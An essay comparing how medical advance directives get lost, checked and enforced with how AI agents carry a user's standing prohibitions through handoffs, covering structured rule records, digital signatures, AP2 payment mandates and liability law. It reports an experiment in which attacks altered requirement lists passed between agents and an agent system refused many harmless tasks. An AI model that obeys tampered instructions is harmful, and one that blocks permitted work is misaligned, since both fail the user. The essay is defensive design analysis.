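| Exception | If a tenant reports danger to life, send safety instructions at once and alert her |
| Who can release it | Ms. Nair only |
| Date | 2 March 2026 |
| Expiry | None; it applies until she withdraws it |
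| Fallback | Save the draft and ask her |

Sun and colleagues tested a four-field record that covers a single blocked action at a handoff. This longer record describes the rule itself, and software could use it to fill in those four fields whenever the rule blocks something. Nobody has tested the longer record, so its benefits are a guess based on the results for the four-field one.

Only the first field comes directly from Ms. Nair. A model would have to propose the others and could get them wrong, for example by limiting the scope to email. The software should show her the completed record once and let her correct it. If the fields and her words later seem to conflict, as in HL7's example of the patient who wants CPR, the agent should take the stricter reading and ask her.

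The format should also define what a blank field means. A blank section on a POLST form means full treatment, but a blank field in an agent's record should leave the prohibition in place. The agent should read a blank exception field as no exception and a blank expiry date as meaning that the prohibition is still in force.

A record like this is about a hundred words long, and fifty of them would fill a good part of an agent's instructions. The software could store the full records separately and give the agent only the exact words and the fallback, while a check on the mail tool uses the rest. Most instructions don't need a record. A preference for metric units can stay as a sentence in a file, since breaking it does little harm and is easy to fix. The eight fields are best kept for rules against actions the user couldn't undo.

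## Checking that a directive is genuine and still in force

A complete record can still be a forgery, an altered copy or a rule that the person has since withdrawn. Someone who finds a directive has four separate things to check, and good evidence on one may not help at all with the others.

| Question | Evidence for a patient's directive | Evidence for a user's directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did this person give it? | A signature, a witness, a clinician who remembers the conversation | A login, or a digital signature made with the user's own key |
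| Has anyone altered it? | The original, or a copy that matches it | A digital signature on the exact text |
| Does it still hold? | An answer from the patient or surrogate, or the latest form in a registry | An answer from the user, or the current version in a central store |
| Does it cover this case? | The wording, and the patient's reasons | The rule's scope and exceptions |

Emergency staff who misread living wills mostly went wrong on whether the document covered the case, and no signature could have helped them.

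### Signatures, witnesses and copies

A witness to a living will can confirm that the person named on it signed it, which matters because there may be no doctor who can vouch for it. According to Miles and colleagues, the two signatures on a POLST indicate that both the patient (or a spokesperson) and the clinician agree with the selected options.

Neither signature shows that the form is unchanged. Tampering is easier to spot on an original than on a photocopy, which may not show that someone used a second pen or scraped out a tick. If only the original counts, a patient can also revoke the order by tearing it up, but there is a risk that the original will be in the wrong building when it is needed.

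A POLST stays in force until someone revokes it, and a patient who can speak may do that at the bedside just by asking for different treatment. The nurse there will know, but the scan at the hospital, the sheet in the nursing home's binder and the entry in the state registry will still have genuine signatures and look as valid as they did the day before.

### The "Do Not Resuscitate" tattoo

In 2017 paramedics brought an unconscious 70-year-old man to Jackson Memorial Hospital in Miami. He had breathing problems, a high blood alcohol level, no identification, and a tattoo across his chest that read "Do Not Resuscitate". The Associated Press reported that he had underlined "Not" and added a signature.

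His doctors described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They first decided not to honour the tattoo, on the principle that they shouldn't choose an irreversible path, according to Medical Xpress' *US man's tattoo leaves doctors with life-or-death dilemma* (2017). They kept him alive and called in the hospital's ethics consultants. Nobody could find a relative to ask.

The consultants advised the doctors to honour the tattoo, because it was most reasonable to infer that it expressed an authentic preference. The doctors wrote a do-not-resuscitate order. According to University of Miami's *‘Do Not Resuscitate’ Tattoo Raises Ethical Issues*, the hospital's social workers only later obtained a copy of the man's out-of-hospital order on a Florida Department of Health form, which agreed with the tattoo. He died the next day.

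The consultants settled the decision, but the doubt remained until the state form resolved it. The tattoo was fairly good evidence that the man had once refused resuscitation, since few people would have those words and a signature put on their chest by accident. It was much weaker evidence that he still refused it, because removing a tattoo is far harder than tearing up a form, and a man who had changed his mind might well still have it.

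Other clinicians disagreed about whether the team's first plan or the ethics consultants' advice was wrong. In *More on an Unconscious Patient with a DNR Tattoo*, Blumenthal, Beamer and colleagues (2018) found it "most troubling" that the team had at first planned to go against such a prominent statement. ACEP Now (2018), a magazine for emergency physicians, called the ethics consultants' advice "questionable". In *Case of the DNR tattoo*, Abbott (2018), a former emergency physician, thought the emergency room had done a great job.

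Abbott's view seems right. The doctors treated the patient while they could still change course, and they used the time to look for better evidence. They had that time only because he hadn't yet gone into cardiac arrest. If his heart had stopped on arrival, they would have had seconds to decide, with only the tattoo as evidence. Gregory Holt, the journal letter's lead author, wanted a faster way to get directives to the medical team and pointed to Oregon's registry as a model.

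### Valid orders that don't match what the patient wants

A genuine, unaltered order can still differ from what the patient wants today. *Factors associated with concordance between POLST orders and current treatment preferences* (Hickman, Torke and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this happens in 29 Indiana nursing homes. Trained interviewers spoke with 123 residents who had made their own decisions and 152 surrogates of residents who couldn't. The interviewers asked about the resident's health, hopes and fears, explained what CPR, help with breathing and hospital stays involve, and then asked which orders the person would choose now.

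The resuscitation order on the existing form matched the answer in 85.8% of cases, the order on artificial nutrition in 66.9%, and the general level of treatment in 63.3%. All three matched in only 44.4% of cases.

Of the forms that refused CPR and artificial nutrition and asked for comfort care only, 68% matched residents' own answers on all three orders, compared with 27% of other forms. That is fortunate, because comfort-only forms depart furthest from the default and losing them does the most harm. When residents' answers differed from their form on the level of treatment, 81% wanted more treatment than the form specified.

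Hickman and colleagues also report that forms matched for 31% of residents and 69% of surrogates, but the second figure looks like a mistake, because it is surrogates' share of all matching forms. The paper's counts imply that about 55% of surrogates had a matching form, so the gap between surrogates and residents is smaller than reported.

A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. The form may have been wrong from the start, or the person may have answered differently because no relative or doctor was in the room. Some preferences were also weak. Of the 153 people whose form didn't match their answers, 86 wanted to update it, and nearly half of those who declined said it was easier to leave it alone or that they didn't feel strongly. About half of the eligible residents and surrogates took part, all in one state.

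Still, an earlier analysis by the same team found that residents with a POLST were much more likely to have orders that matched their current preferences than residents without one.

### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature can show with near certainty whether a directive has been altered. Ms. Nair's phone could hold a secret number called a private key. Software would combine the key with the exact text of her rule to produce a signature, which is a short string of characters. Anyone with the matching public key could then run a check that succeeds only if her private key signed exactly that text, so changing even one comma would make the check fail.

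The check proves that whoever controls the key signed those words. If only her fingerprint unlocks the key, a valid signature is good evidence that the rule came from her, but if the key belongs to one of her agents, the signature shows only that the agent's software signed the text. Surapani and colleagues similarly point out that knowing which agent sent a request doesn't establish that the agent may do what it asks on a person's behalf.

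A signature also can't show that a directive is missing. If a summary omits Ms. Nair's signed rule, the next agent has nothing to check and no reason to suspect that a rule is missing. Signing helps with lost rules only if the recipient refuses to work without a signed list.

### An experiment with signed lists

Chen and colleagues built a system that refuses to act on a decision that violates the user's requirements. One agent reads the user's request and lists each mandatory requirement as an exact quotation, together with a condition that ordinary code can test. The code discards any item whose quotation isn't in the request, then signs the list with that agent's key. The receiving software checks the signature, and code compares the final decision with every condition. If the decision fails, the agents get one chance to correct it. If it fails again, the system takes no action.

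The researchers tested it on invented office decisions, such as granting computer access or setting up a new supplier. They counted an outcome as unsafe if the system went ahead with a decision that broke one of the user's original requirements. For comparison, the same models worked with a structured list that nobody signed or checked. The main model, Qwen3-8B, did 48 tasks under each condition and faced three kinds of attack, while the other two models did 36 tasks and faced two kinds.

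| Model | Handoff | Unsafe under attack | Unsafe with no attack | Correct with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Unsigned | 69.4% | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Signed and checked | 9.0% | 14.6% | 43.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Unsigned | 41.7% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Signed and checked | 5.6% | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | Unsigned | 51.4% | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| gemma-4-12b | Signed and checked | 8.3% | 16.7% | 77.8% |

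With Qwen3-8B, the large fall from 69.4% to 9.0% came mostly from the system refusing to act. Even with no attack, it refused in 39.6% of tasks and completed no more tasks correctly than before. The signature contributed little to the improvement without an attack, since an unsigned list with the same checks was also unsafe in 14.6% of those tasks.

The signature mattered when someone changed the list on its way between agents. Without a signature, Qwen3-8B made unsafe decisions in 79.2% of those tasks, because the code enforced the altered requirement. When the list was signed, no model made an unsafe decision, but none made a correct one either, because the system stopped as soon as the signature check failed.

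The other two models seldom broke requirements when nobody was attacking them, so they had little to gain from the list in ordinary use. They did slightly worse with it, mainly because the list contained mistakes that the code then enforced. In 8 of 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable list.

Signing a wrong requirement doesn't correct it, and the signature will still be valid. Chen and colleagues tested this too, and every unsafe decision in that test involved a list that was already corrupt when the software signed it. When they gave Qwen3-8B's system a correct list in the main experiment, it made no unsafe decisions in any condition. The weak point is therefore the step where a model turns the user's words into requirements.

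Chen and colleagues recommend that the user confirm any requirement that authorises an irreversible action before the software signs it, though they didn't test this. This confirmation would fit well with showing Ms. Nair the record of her rule once and letting her correct the fields.

### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most developed published design for signed user intent. It covers purchases, where a bank or shop may later need evidence of what the customer approved.

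Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to show her its interpretation of her request before she leaves it to work alone. She approves that interpretation on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model, and identifies herself, for example with a fingerprint. Her approval becomes a signed "open mandate" with limits such as the shop, item, price and dates.

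When the agent finds the shoes, it uses its own key to sign a "closed mandate" for that exact purchase. The merchant checks the goods against the limits in the open mandate, and the payment companies check the amount and the payee. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in ordinary code, so an agent can't use persuasion to get past the limits.

A mandate is a permission, so an agent that loses it can't make the payment. Ms. Nair's mail tool could work the same way, blocking any email without her signed approval.

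The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants or how one agent passes a mandate to another, two matters that caused much of the trouble in the handoff experiments. In some set-ups the signing key belongs to the company that provides the agent, so the signature shows that the company vouches for the user's approval.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent language models from being manipulated, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and use the limits to cap the damage. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis, confirms that a chain of valid mandates can authorise a purchase the user never intended. If a customer's limits allow any shoes under $100, an agent can buy her the wrong shoes even though every signature is valid.

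Most of this is still only a design. *Beyond the Mandate*, from August 2026, treats public deployments as still to come. Nishant Kaushik is chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards. He says Google has contributed AP2 to the alliance for standardisation. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a companion format for proving to banks and card networks what the user approved.

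### Expiry dates

AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest lifetime that still lets the agent finish its task. In one of its published examples, the mandate lasts one hour. A short lifetime works well for a permission, because if it expires too early, the agent only has to ask again.

When a prohibition has an expiry date, the forbidden action becomes possible once that date passes. If Ms. Nair's rule expired after 30 days, the agent could start sending emails on day 31 without anyone having decided that it should.

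In medicine, a patient whose refusal has expired likewise goes back to receiving full treatment. Hickman and colleagues found no association between a form's age and whether it matched the patient's current preferences, and they conclude that expiry dates are unwarranted. If older forms are no less accurate, an expiry date is no more likely to cancel an outdated order than one the patient still wants.

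This is a reasonable conclusion for the forms they studied, but half of those were no more than 11 months old. The study provides little evidence about a form from six years ago, and Zive and colleagues found that Oregon's forms are getting older by the time they are needed. A review date would deal with both concerns. On that date, or when the patient's condition changes, someone would ask the patient whether the order still reflects their wishes, and it would stay in force until there was an answer.

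### Revoking a directive when there are many copies

Copying a directive makes it less likely to be lost but harder to withdraw. If Ms. Nair cancels her rule on Tuesday, a subagent that received a copy on Monday will keep following it, and the signature on that copy will still pass every check.

The usual solution is to keep one authoritative version and treat all others as copies. Each copy would include a version number and the location of the authoritative version. An agent could read and draft from its copy, but check the authoritative version before doing anything irreversible. If it can't reach that version, it should still obey any prohibition in its copy but not rely on a permission it can't confirm.

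A POLST registry is medicine's nearest equivalent, but it stays current only if someone reports each change a patient makes at the bedside.

When two versions of a directive disagree, the one stated later should normally take precedence, provided that it came from someone entitled to change the directive. The date of a document can be misleading. A summary that an agent writes on Wednesday may repeat a permission that Ms. Nair withdrew on Tuesday, and a hospital's newest document may be a recent scan of an old form. If the agent can't tell which version is later, it should follow the stricter one and ask her. A doctor should also ask the patient or surrogate first. If neither can answer, choosing the stricter version doesn't help much, because a doctor can do serious harm both by treating and by not treating.

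### The cost of strict checks

Chen and colleagues also tried extra checks on the list before signing. The checks stopped every unsafe decision caused by a requirement that was already corrupt, but they also blocked 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 22.2% with gemma-4-12b and 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b.

Those figures overstate how much useful work the checks blocked. Of the 34 harmless requests the checks refused across the three models, 16 would have ended in an unsafe decision because of the model's own mistakes, and 13 had failed anyway without the extra checks. So out of 120 tasks, the checks blocked five that the system would otherwise have completed correctly. However, the researchers wrote the checks with the wording of their own test material in mind, so the checks could do worse on requests from real users.

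In medicine, the patient is the one harmed when a strict check excludes a genuine directive. Johns Hopkins Hospital required a physical copy, so a patient who had left her signed form on the fridge at home was no better off than one who had never signed. A rule that accepted only originals would have excluded the copy that confirmed the tattoo in Miami.

### Asking for less proof to stop than to proceed

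The amount of proof an agent needs should depend on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose a message tells Ms. Nair's agent to stop sending emails, and let *q* be the probability that the message is genuine and current. With *L* and *D* again standing for the losses from wrongly sending an email and wrongly holding one back, the agent should obey each kind of message when:

- for a message to stop: *q* > *D* ÷ (*D* + *L*)
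- for a message to proceed: *q* > *L* ÷ (*D* + *L*)

With the values used earlier for a rent reminder, *L* = 100 and *D* = 5, the agent should obey a message telling it to stop if there is at least a 5% chance that the message is genuine, but it should obey a message telling it to proceed only if that chance is above 95%. It should therefore pause and ask if it gets a misspelt "stop" from an unfamiliar phone number, but a subagent's report that "she's fine with it" would not be enough for it to send anything.

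A low threshold could let other people stall the agent, though not when the sender is plainly someone other than Ms. Nair. If a tenant writes "please stop all emails," the message is almost certainly not her instruction, so the agent can carry on.

Stopping may do lasting damage, though, if an agent halts halfway through moving a company's files or an hour before a payment deadline. The better rule is to require less proof for whichever option the user can undo.

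In medicine that rule usually has the opposite result, so doctors should want more proof to withhold CPR than to give it. The Miami doctors applied this standard. It also explains why a patient needs signatures to refuse CPR but can cancel the refusal just by saying so.

Taken too far, however, the rule would defeat every refusal, because some doubt always remains. If a doctor thinks that letting someone die who wanted CPR is 20 times as bad as resuscitating someone who had refused it, the same formula tells her to follow a refusal only when she is more than 95% sure of it. Resuscitation orders in Hickman and colleagues' study matched current preferences 85.8% of the time. If that rate holds for refusals, she would need further evidence before following any form. Following a form at 85.8% makes sense only if wrongly letting someone die is less than about six times as bad as wrongly resuscitating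 someone.

Many people who are already dying might put the ratio far below six, since resuscitation may offer them little except a harder death. The judgement is also theirs to make, and they make it by signing the form. So when the heart has stopped, an ordinary signed order should be enough, even if it is a photocopy.

When there are minutes to spare, a crew may be able to give temporary help while someone checks the directive. Suppose Mr. Hale's crew had heard about his refusal only from a nurse who half remembered it. They could have helped him breathe with a mask while someone phoned the hospital. If the mask had kept him alive, they would have avoided both forcing a tube on him and letting him die because of an unconfirmed report.

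## Who has the duty to look for a directive

No federal rule in the United States required anyone to phone the hospital about Mr. Hale. A call would have happened only if a nurse or a member of the crew had thought of it.

Four parties could have the duty to make sure a directive is found. The person who gave it can carry it and tell people about it. The sender, such as a discharging hospital or an agent writing a handoff, can pass it on. The receiver can search for it before acting, and a registry operator can keep a copy and answer queries. American federal law leaves most of the work to the patient.

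### What federal law requires of American hospitals

The Patient Self-Determination Act of 1990 applies to hospitals, nursing homes, home health agencies and hospices that take money from Medicare or Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes. Under the Act's current regulation, 42 CFR 489.102 (eCFR, *Requirements for providers*), a hospital must give each adult inpatient written information about the right to refuse treatment and to make an advance directive. It must record in a prominent part of the chart whether the patient has one. It must also follow state law on directives, train its staff, and not discriminate against patients based on whether they have a directive.

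The regulation doesn't require a hospital to search for a patient's directive, obtain a copy or forward one to the next place that treats the patient. Ambulance services aren't on the regulation's list of providers.

Two commenters raised this gap before the rule was final, asking that hospitals collect a copy of each directive or note where it was. The Health Care Financing Administration, which then ran Medicare, replied in the final rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Advance Directives* (1995), that the statute required neither. The agency expected that the patient would provide the document when asked, or that it "will be located when its use becomes necessary". The emergency department studies show that this often doesn't happen.

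The agency agreed that a hospital should make a "reasonable effort" to learn whether a patient has a directive, but for most patients it defined this as handing out the information and recording whether they had one. If a patient arrives unable to communicate, the hospital should have follow-up procedures to find out, which is the closest thing to a search in the rule. The agency would not hold a hospital responsible for failing to follow a directive that the patient never provided. States could set a higher standard.

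Federal offices that surveyed providers found reported compliance between 97% and 100%. But a hospital can comply with this law by recording that a patient has a directive without ever seeing the document, so directives can keep going missing even when compliance is almost perfect.

### Immunity and the 2023 uniform act

State law governs most of what happens once a directive is found, and it usually protects clinicians who act in good faith from lawsuits, prosecution and professional discipline. Without this immunity, a doctor who followed a refusal that looked genuine could be sued if the patient had revoked it, and many doctors would treat patients despite their refusals, to be safe.

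In 2023, the Uniform Law Commission published a new Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, a model statute for states to adopt. It protects clinicians who in good faith follow a directive they reasonably believe is valid, and those who decline to follow one they reasonably believe is invalid. It requires more of them than the federal rule does. When a patient can't decide, the professional in charge must make a reasonable effort to find out whether there is a surrogate. A professional who learns of a written directive must request a copy for the record. These duties apply only in states that enact the act.

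Where clinicians are liable only once they learn of a directive, the law gives them little reason to look for one. A hospital that never looked has a defence if it is sued for ignoring a refusal, and it would lose that defence if it looked and found the refusal. Probably few clinicians avoid looking in order to keep that defence.

### Victoria's duty to search

The Australian state of Victoria puts the duty on the receiver. Before treating a patient who can't decide, a health practitioner there must make reasonable efforts to locate both an advance directive and the surrogate. The Victorian health department's *A guide to the Medical Treatment Planning and Decisions Act 2016* (2019) suggests where to look:

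- the patient's clinical record
- family or friends who are present
- the surrogate, next of kin or emergency contact
- the family doctor
- any nursing home or other facility the patient may have attended.

A practitioner who doesn't make a reasonable search for a directive commits unprofessional conduct, and the professional board can discipline them. How much searching is reasonable depends on how urgent the treatment is. In an emergency, a practitioner should never delay treatment to search, but must follow a refusal that is readily available. Mr. Hale's crew would therefore have had no duty to phone the hospital if calling would have delayed his treatment, but the doctors considering further treatment the next morning would have had to search.

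In Victoria, when a search finds neither a directive nor a surrogate, routine treatment can go ahead with a note in the record. Outside an emergency, treatment that involves significant risk, distress or intrusion into the body needs the consent of the Public Advocate, a state official.

It is unclear whether the duty has made directives easier to find. Panozzo and colleagues examined the files of patients in Victoria who died in 2016 and 2017, before the Act took effect in March 2018.

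Tasmania's *Guardianship and Administration Amendment (Advance Care Directives) Act 2021* similarly requires a guardian to take reasonable steps to find out whether the person has given a directive.

### What an English court said about family doctors

Panozzo and colleagues, citing a news report, overstate the scope of a British High Court ruling when they write that it requires all general practitioners (GPs) to pass planning documents to any other service treating the patient.

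Mr Justice Hayden decided *NHS Cumbria CCG v Rushton* in December 2018 in the Court of Protection, which handles decisions for people in England and Wales who can't make their own. *ADRTs, medical obligations and decision-making relation in CANH*, a legal commentary from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, quotes the judgment at length. Jillian Rushton, a retired nurse, had signed an advance decision, the English term for a refusal of treatment made in advance, and sent it to her GP. It refused all treatment if she collapsed, even if her life was at risk. In December 2015 she fell and suffered a severe head injury.

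The hospital didn't have the document. When staff learned that one existed, they phoned the GP, who checked his system and, according to the note of the call, said the only directive in place was about resuscitation. A few days later doctors put a feeding tube into her stomach. When the case came to court almost three years later, she had a severe disorder of consciousness and was still being fed through the tube. Hayden had little doubt that inserting it went against her written decision.

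He then said that when an advance decision is in a GP's records, "there is an onerous burden on the GP" to make it available to hospital clinicians "wherever possible". A copy should go into the hospital's records, he said, and a summary over the phone will rarely, if ever, be enough. A summary weakened Mrs Rushton's directive, just as an AI agent's summary can weaken a rule.

Hayden was discussing advance decisions, so this passage doesn't support the claim about all planning documents. He also qualified the duty with "wherever possible". He didn't investigate who was responsible for the mistake, and he decided Mrs Rushton's future care based on her best interests. His remark is strong guidance from a senior judge, but a patient probably couldn't rely on it as a rule to win a case against a GP.

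An adviser at the Medical Defence Union, which advises and defends doctors, told Pulse Today that the responsibility set out in the ruling applies to GPs who know the patient has been admitted, and that they should send a written copy. But a hospital that doesn't know about the document may have no reason to contact the GP, who then won't know about the admission. A registry would help, but as Mental Capacity Law and Policy points out, England has a central register for documents that appoint a surrogate and none for advance decisions.

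### Doctors Hospital of Augusta v. Alicea

An American case shows that delivering a directive sometimes helps little. The facts come from the Georgia Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Doctors Hospital of Augusta et al. v. Alicea, Administratrix*. The hospital and its surgeon had asked for a ruling without a trial, so the judges had to take disputed facts in the family's favour.

Bucilla Stephenson, 91, had signed an advance directive naming her granddaughter, Jacqueline Alicea, as her surrogate. She had also chosen not to have her life prolonged in certain conditions, including a terminal illness, and had told Alicea that she didn't want to depend on a machine to live. When she fell ill with pneumonia in March 2012, Alicea took her to the hospital and handed over the document.

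Staff put the directive in the medical record, but not behind the admission tab at the front, where hospital policy required it. Alicea also told the surgeon, Phillip Catalano, that there should be no CPR and "no heroic measures". She told another doctor to call her before anyone intubated her grandmother, and he wrote this in his notes.

Catalano did not read the directive or the notes. On 5 March he operated on Stephenson's lung under general anaesthesia, without telling Alicea that the operation required a breathing tube. Two days later, at about four in the morning, nurses phoned him at home because Stephenson was struggling to breathe. One asked whether he wanted to call Alicea before ordering intubation. He replied, "I'm not going to call her at six o'clock in the morning." Another doctor then inserted the tube.

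Alicea's husband found Stephenson on a ventilator when he visited a few hours later. Nurses needed 15 to 20 minutes to find the directive in the record. Alicea then agreed to further procedures, because the alternative was to have the ventilator removed and let her grandmother suffocate. A week later, when Stephenson's kidneys were failing, Alicea authorised the ventilator's removal. Stephenson died on 17 March.

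Catalano explained that he could take the tube out later but couldn't undo a death. This usual argument for treating by default is a good one when nobody knows what the patient wants, but here a surrogate had left her home, work and mobile numbers, and the nurse had suggested calling her. To the family, removing the tube was also different from never inserting it. Stephenson had wanted to spare Alicea that decision because Alicea had already had to make it for her father.

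The defendants claimed immunity under a Georgia statute that protects providers who don't comply with a surrogate's decision, as long as they promptly tell the surrogate. The court rejected the claim at that stage, holding that the statute protects a provider who acts in "good faith reliance" on the surrogate's decision, either by following it or by openly declining to. There was ample evidence that Catalano had made the decision himself, without reference to Alicea's. If so, he would have to defend his decision without immunity.

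The court left it to a trial to decide whether he or the hospital was liable, and it didn't create a duty to search for unknown directives. Under Georgia law, the patient or surrogate is responsible for telling the provider that a directive exists. The provider must then put any copy it receives in the record and consult a surrogate it knows about. But the court adopted a definition of good faith that includes a belief that "known circumstances do not require further investigation". A doctor who has heard that there is a directive but doesn't open it would have trouble meeting that test.

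### Later lawsuits over unwanted treatment

Hospitals sued over unwanted life-saving treatment have long argued that being alive can't count as an injury, but that defence has become weaker. In 2019 a Montana jury awarded Rodney Knoepfle about $400,000 after a hospital in Helena resuscitated him despite an order against it. A New York trial court dismissed Elaine Greenberg's suit over treatment that she said her husband had refused in writing, because it considered the suit a claim for "wrongful life". In 2022 an appeal court let her malpractice claim go ahead.

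In England, Brenda Grant made an advance decision refusing life-prolonging treatment, including food, but the hospital misplaced it (Gilmartin, 2018, *Advance decisions*). The NHS kept her alive against her wishes and later paid £45,000.

These cases make it more expensive for a hospital to lose or ignore a directive it already has. They do much less for a patient whose form is in a drawer at home, because a court still needs a reason to think the hospital should have known about it.

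### What the law says when an AI agent ignores its user

In law, an agent is a person who acts on someone else's behalf, such as a letting agent, and who has a duty to follow the client's lawful instructions. If Ms. Nair had hired a letting agent who sent eleven emails after she had forbidden it, she could sue him for any loss this caused.

Her software owes her no such duty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. This can leave her worse off than if she had hired someone. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. If one of the eleven emails offered a tenant lower rent and the tenant accepted, she might have to argue that the deal doesn't bind her.

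She could try to recover her loss from the vendor, but consumer terms make that difficult. OpenAI's terms for American users in 2025, for example, provided the service "as is" and capped the company's liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was greater. Courts don't always enforce such limits, and consumer law in other countries can override them.

Two recent laws move some responsibility towards companies. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case. In the European Union, the Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers the destruction of data that a consumer doesn't use for work, so someone whose private inbox was deleted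 by an agent might have a claim if the software was defective. It wouldn't help Ms. Nair, whose loss came from business emails sent without her approval.

Neither law creates a duty to look for a user's earlier instructions. A court could find a product that loses them defective or its maker negligent, but a user would have to sue first.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track, a setting that major browsers added from about 2011, was a test of whether companies obey a standing directive when they have no duty to. Once a user turned it on, every request the browser sent to a website included a short signal that the user did not want to be tracked, so websites did not have to look for the directive.

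Most websites ignored the Do Not Track signal. No American law required them to obey it, and a 2013 California law only required them to disclose how they responded. When Microsoft announced in 2012 that it would turn the setting on by default in Internet Explorer, advertisers argued that a default didn't show what the user had chosen. The group working on a technical standard closed in 2019, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

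Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, works in almost the same way technically. The browser sends a signal that the user doesn't want the site to sell or share their personal data. But California's regulations require businesses covered by the state's privacy law to treat the signal as a valid opt-out. Several other states now have similar requirements.

The California rules also settle some questions that cause trouble for AI agents. If the signal conflicts with a permission the user gave a particular business earlier, the business must follow the signal, though it may point out the conflict and ask for consent. If the signal stops arriving, the business may not treat its absence as permission. Ms. Nair needs the same protection when a summary omits her rule. Since January 2026, businesses must show users whether they have processed the opt-out, so users can notice when a business hasn't.

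California has enforced the duty:

| Company | Date | Payment | Allegation about opt-outs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Did not process the browser signal |
| Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Kept sharing data after users opted out, including by the signal |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Did not honour opt-outs made through the signal |
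| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Applied some opt-outs only to one device or service |

Disney's alleged failure closely resembles that of an assistant that follows a rule in one project but doesn't carry it into the next. These cases don't show what share of websites obey the signal, but companies can now be penalized for ignoring it, which was never true of Do Not Track.

Until recently, a user needed a browser or add-on that could send the signal. California's Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, requires browser makers to include an easy-to-find setting for it from January 2027. A browser maker that complies isn't liable if a website ignores the signal. The state thus makes browser makers responsible for offering the signal and websites responsible for honoring it.

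A website can easily meet its duty under these rules because it only has to read a signal it has already received, not search for the user's wishes. Global Privacy Control expresses one choice in a fixed form, whereas an instruction like "never send anything until I approve it" has to be interpreted. A similar signal for agents would therefore work best for a few common prohibitions.

### Agents that work across organisations

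A user's directive may also have to reach agents that belong to other companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent and can impose a rule on all of them. In the second, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, and none can change another's agents on its own. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, with no central authority.

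Ms. Nair's agent and its subagents are in the first situation, so their vendor could make every one of them check her rule. But if her agent asked a plumbing company's agent to arrange a visit, her vendor couldn't stop that agent from writing to the tenant directly. The plumber's agent would need both the rule and a reason to obey it. Reid and colleagues set out to identify who can act on each risk and where nobody can, but they make no policy recommendations, so they don't settle who should have the duty.

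Surapani and colleagues ask more of the receiving side. They argue that authorisation should be decided each time an agent tries to use a tool, based on whose authority it is using, for what task, and within what limits, not on a valid login alone. They also want every important action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably meet all three requirements.

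A check like this would help with the plumber's agent if the plumber's company had agreed to run one. But the check can enforce only the limits it receives. If Ms. Nair's agent asked for a visit without mentioning that she must approve all messages to tenants, the plumber's system could treat a message to a tenant as authorised and send it.

### The case against making the receiver search

Searching takes time, and most searches find nothing. The American agency estimated in the 1990s that recording whether a directive exists takes three minutes per patient, or 750,000 hours for the 15 million patients it expected the rule to cover in a year. Commenters objected that explaining directives and following up would take 15 to 30 minutes. None of these estimates included looking for a document.

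The Victorian study suggests that a hospital that phoned the general practice of every patient without an alert would have made about seven calls for each patient with a planning document and 36 for each written statement of wishes. At ten minutes a call, that is six hours per statement. This could be worth it before weeks of intensive care, but not before every minor treatment.

Another objection is that searching for directives can invade privacy. To find one, a hospital may have to open old records or tell a neighbour that someone is unconscious. An AI agent that searched everything for rules would read much that was irrelevant to its task. If Ms. Nair's agent went through her private messages before emailing a tenant, it might find her exact rule next to a note about her chemotherapy. The problem is worse with agents from other companies, which could easily collect information about a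 user by asking for all of her instructions.

Receivers also worry about being blamed for directives they couldn't have found. A doctor who phoned the patient's daughter and GP could still be sued because a lawyer had a copy. If courts judged doctors by the outcome, doctors might search too long or stop trusting any directive they hadn't confirmed in several places.

These are good objections to an unlimited duty, but they apply much less to Victoria's rule, which requires practitioners only to make a reasonable effort to find a directive. The cost and privacy objections are also much weaker when the receiver has one known place to look.

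### Dividing the duty

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a lost directive, that is often the sender. A GP's practice already knows which patients have a document, but a receiver doesn't, so it has to ask about every patient. In the Victorian study, the practices would have had to send documents for 21 patients, while the hospital would have had to ask about all 144 whose files the researchers checked.

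The table compares who could do what, and why nobody on it can carry the whole duty.

| Who has the duty | For a patient's directive | For a user's directive | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person who gave it | Carry a copy and tell relatives | Put the rule in an instruction file | May be unconscious, or not know that the rule was lost |
| The sender | Send a copy at discharge or when the patient signs | Copy the exact words into every summary and handoff | May not know who will act next |
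| The receiver | Check the record and ask the surrogate | Check the current rules before an irreversible action | Can't find what nobody sent or stored |
| The registry's keeper | Answer crews at any hour | Keep one current version for every agent | Has only what people submit |

Oregon law requires health professionals to submit POLST forms to a central registry, so the sender does not need to know where the patient will go next, and the receiver has one place to check. GPs in England have the harder task of finding out which hospital admitted the patient.

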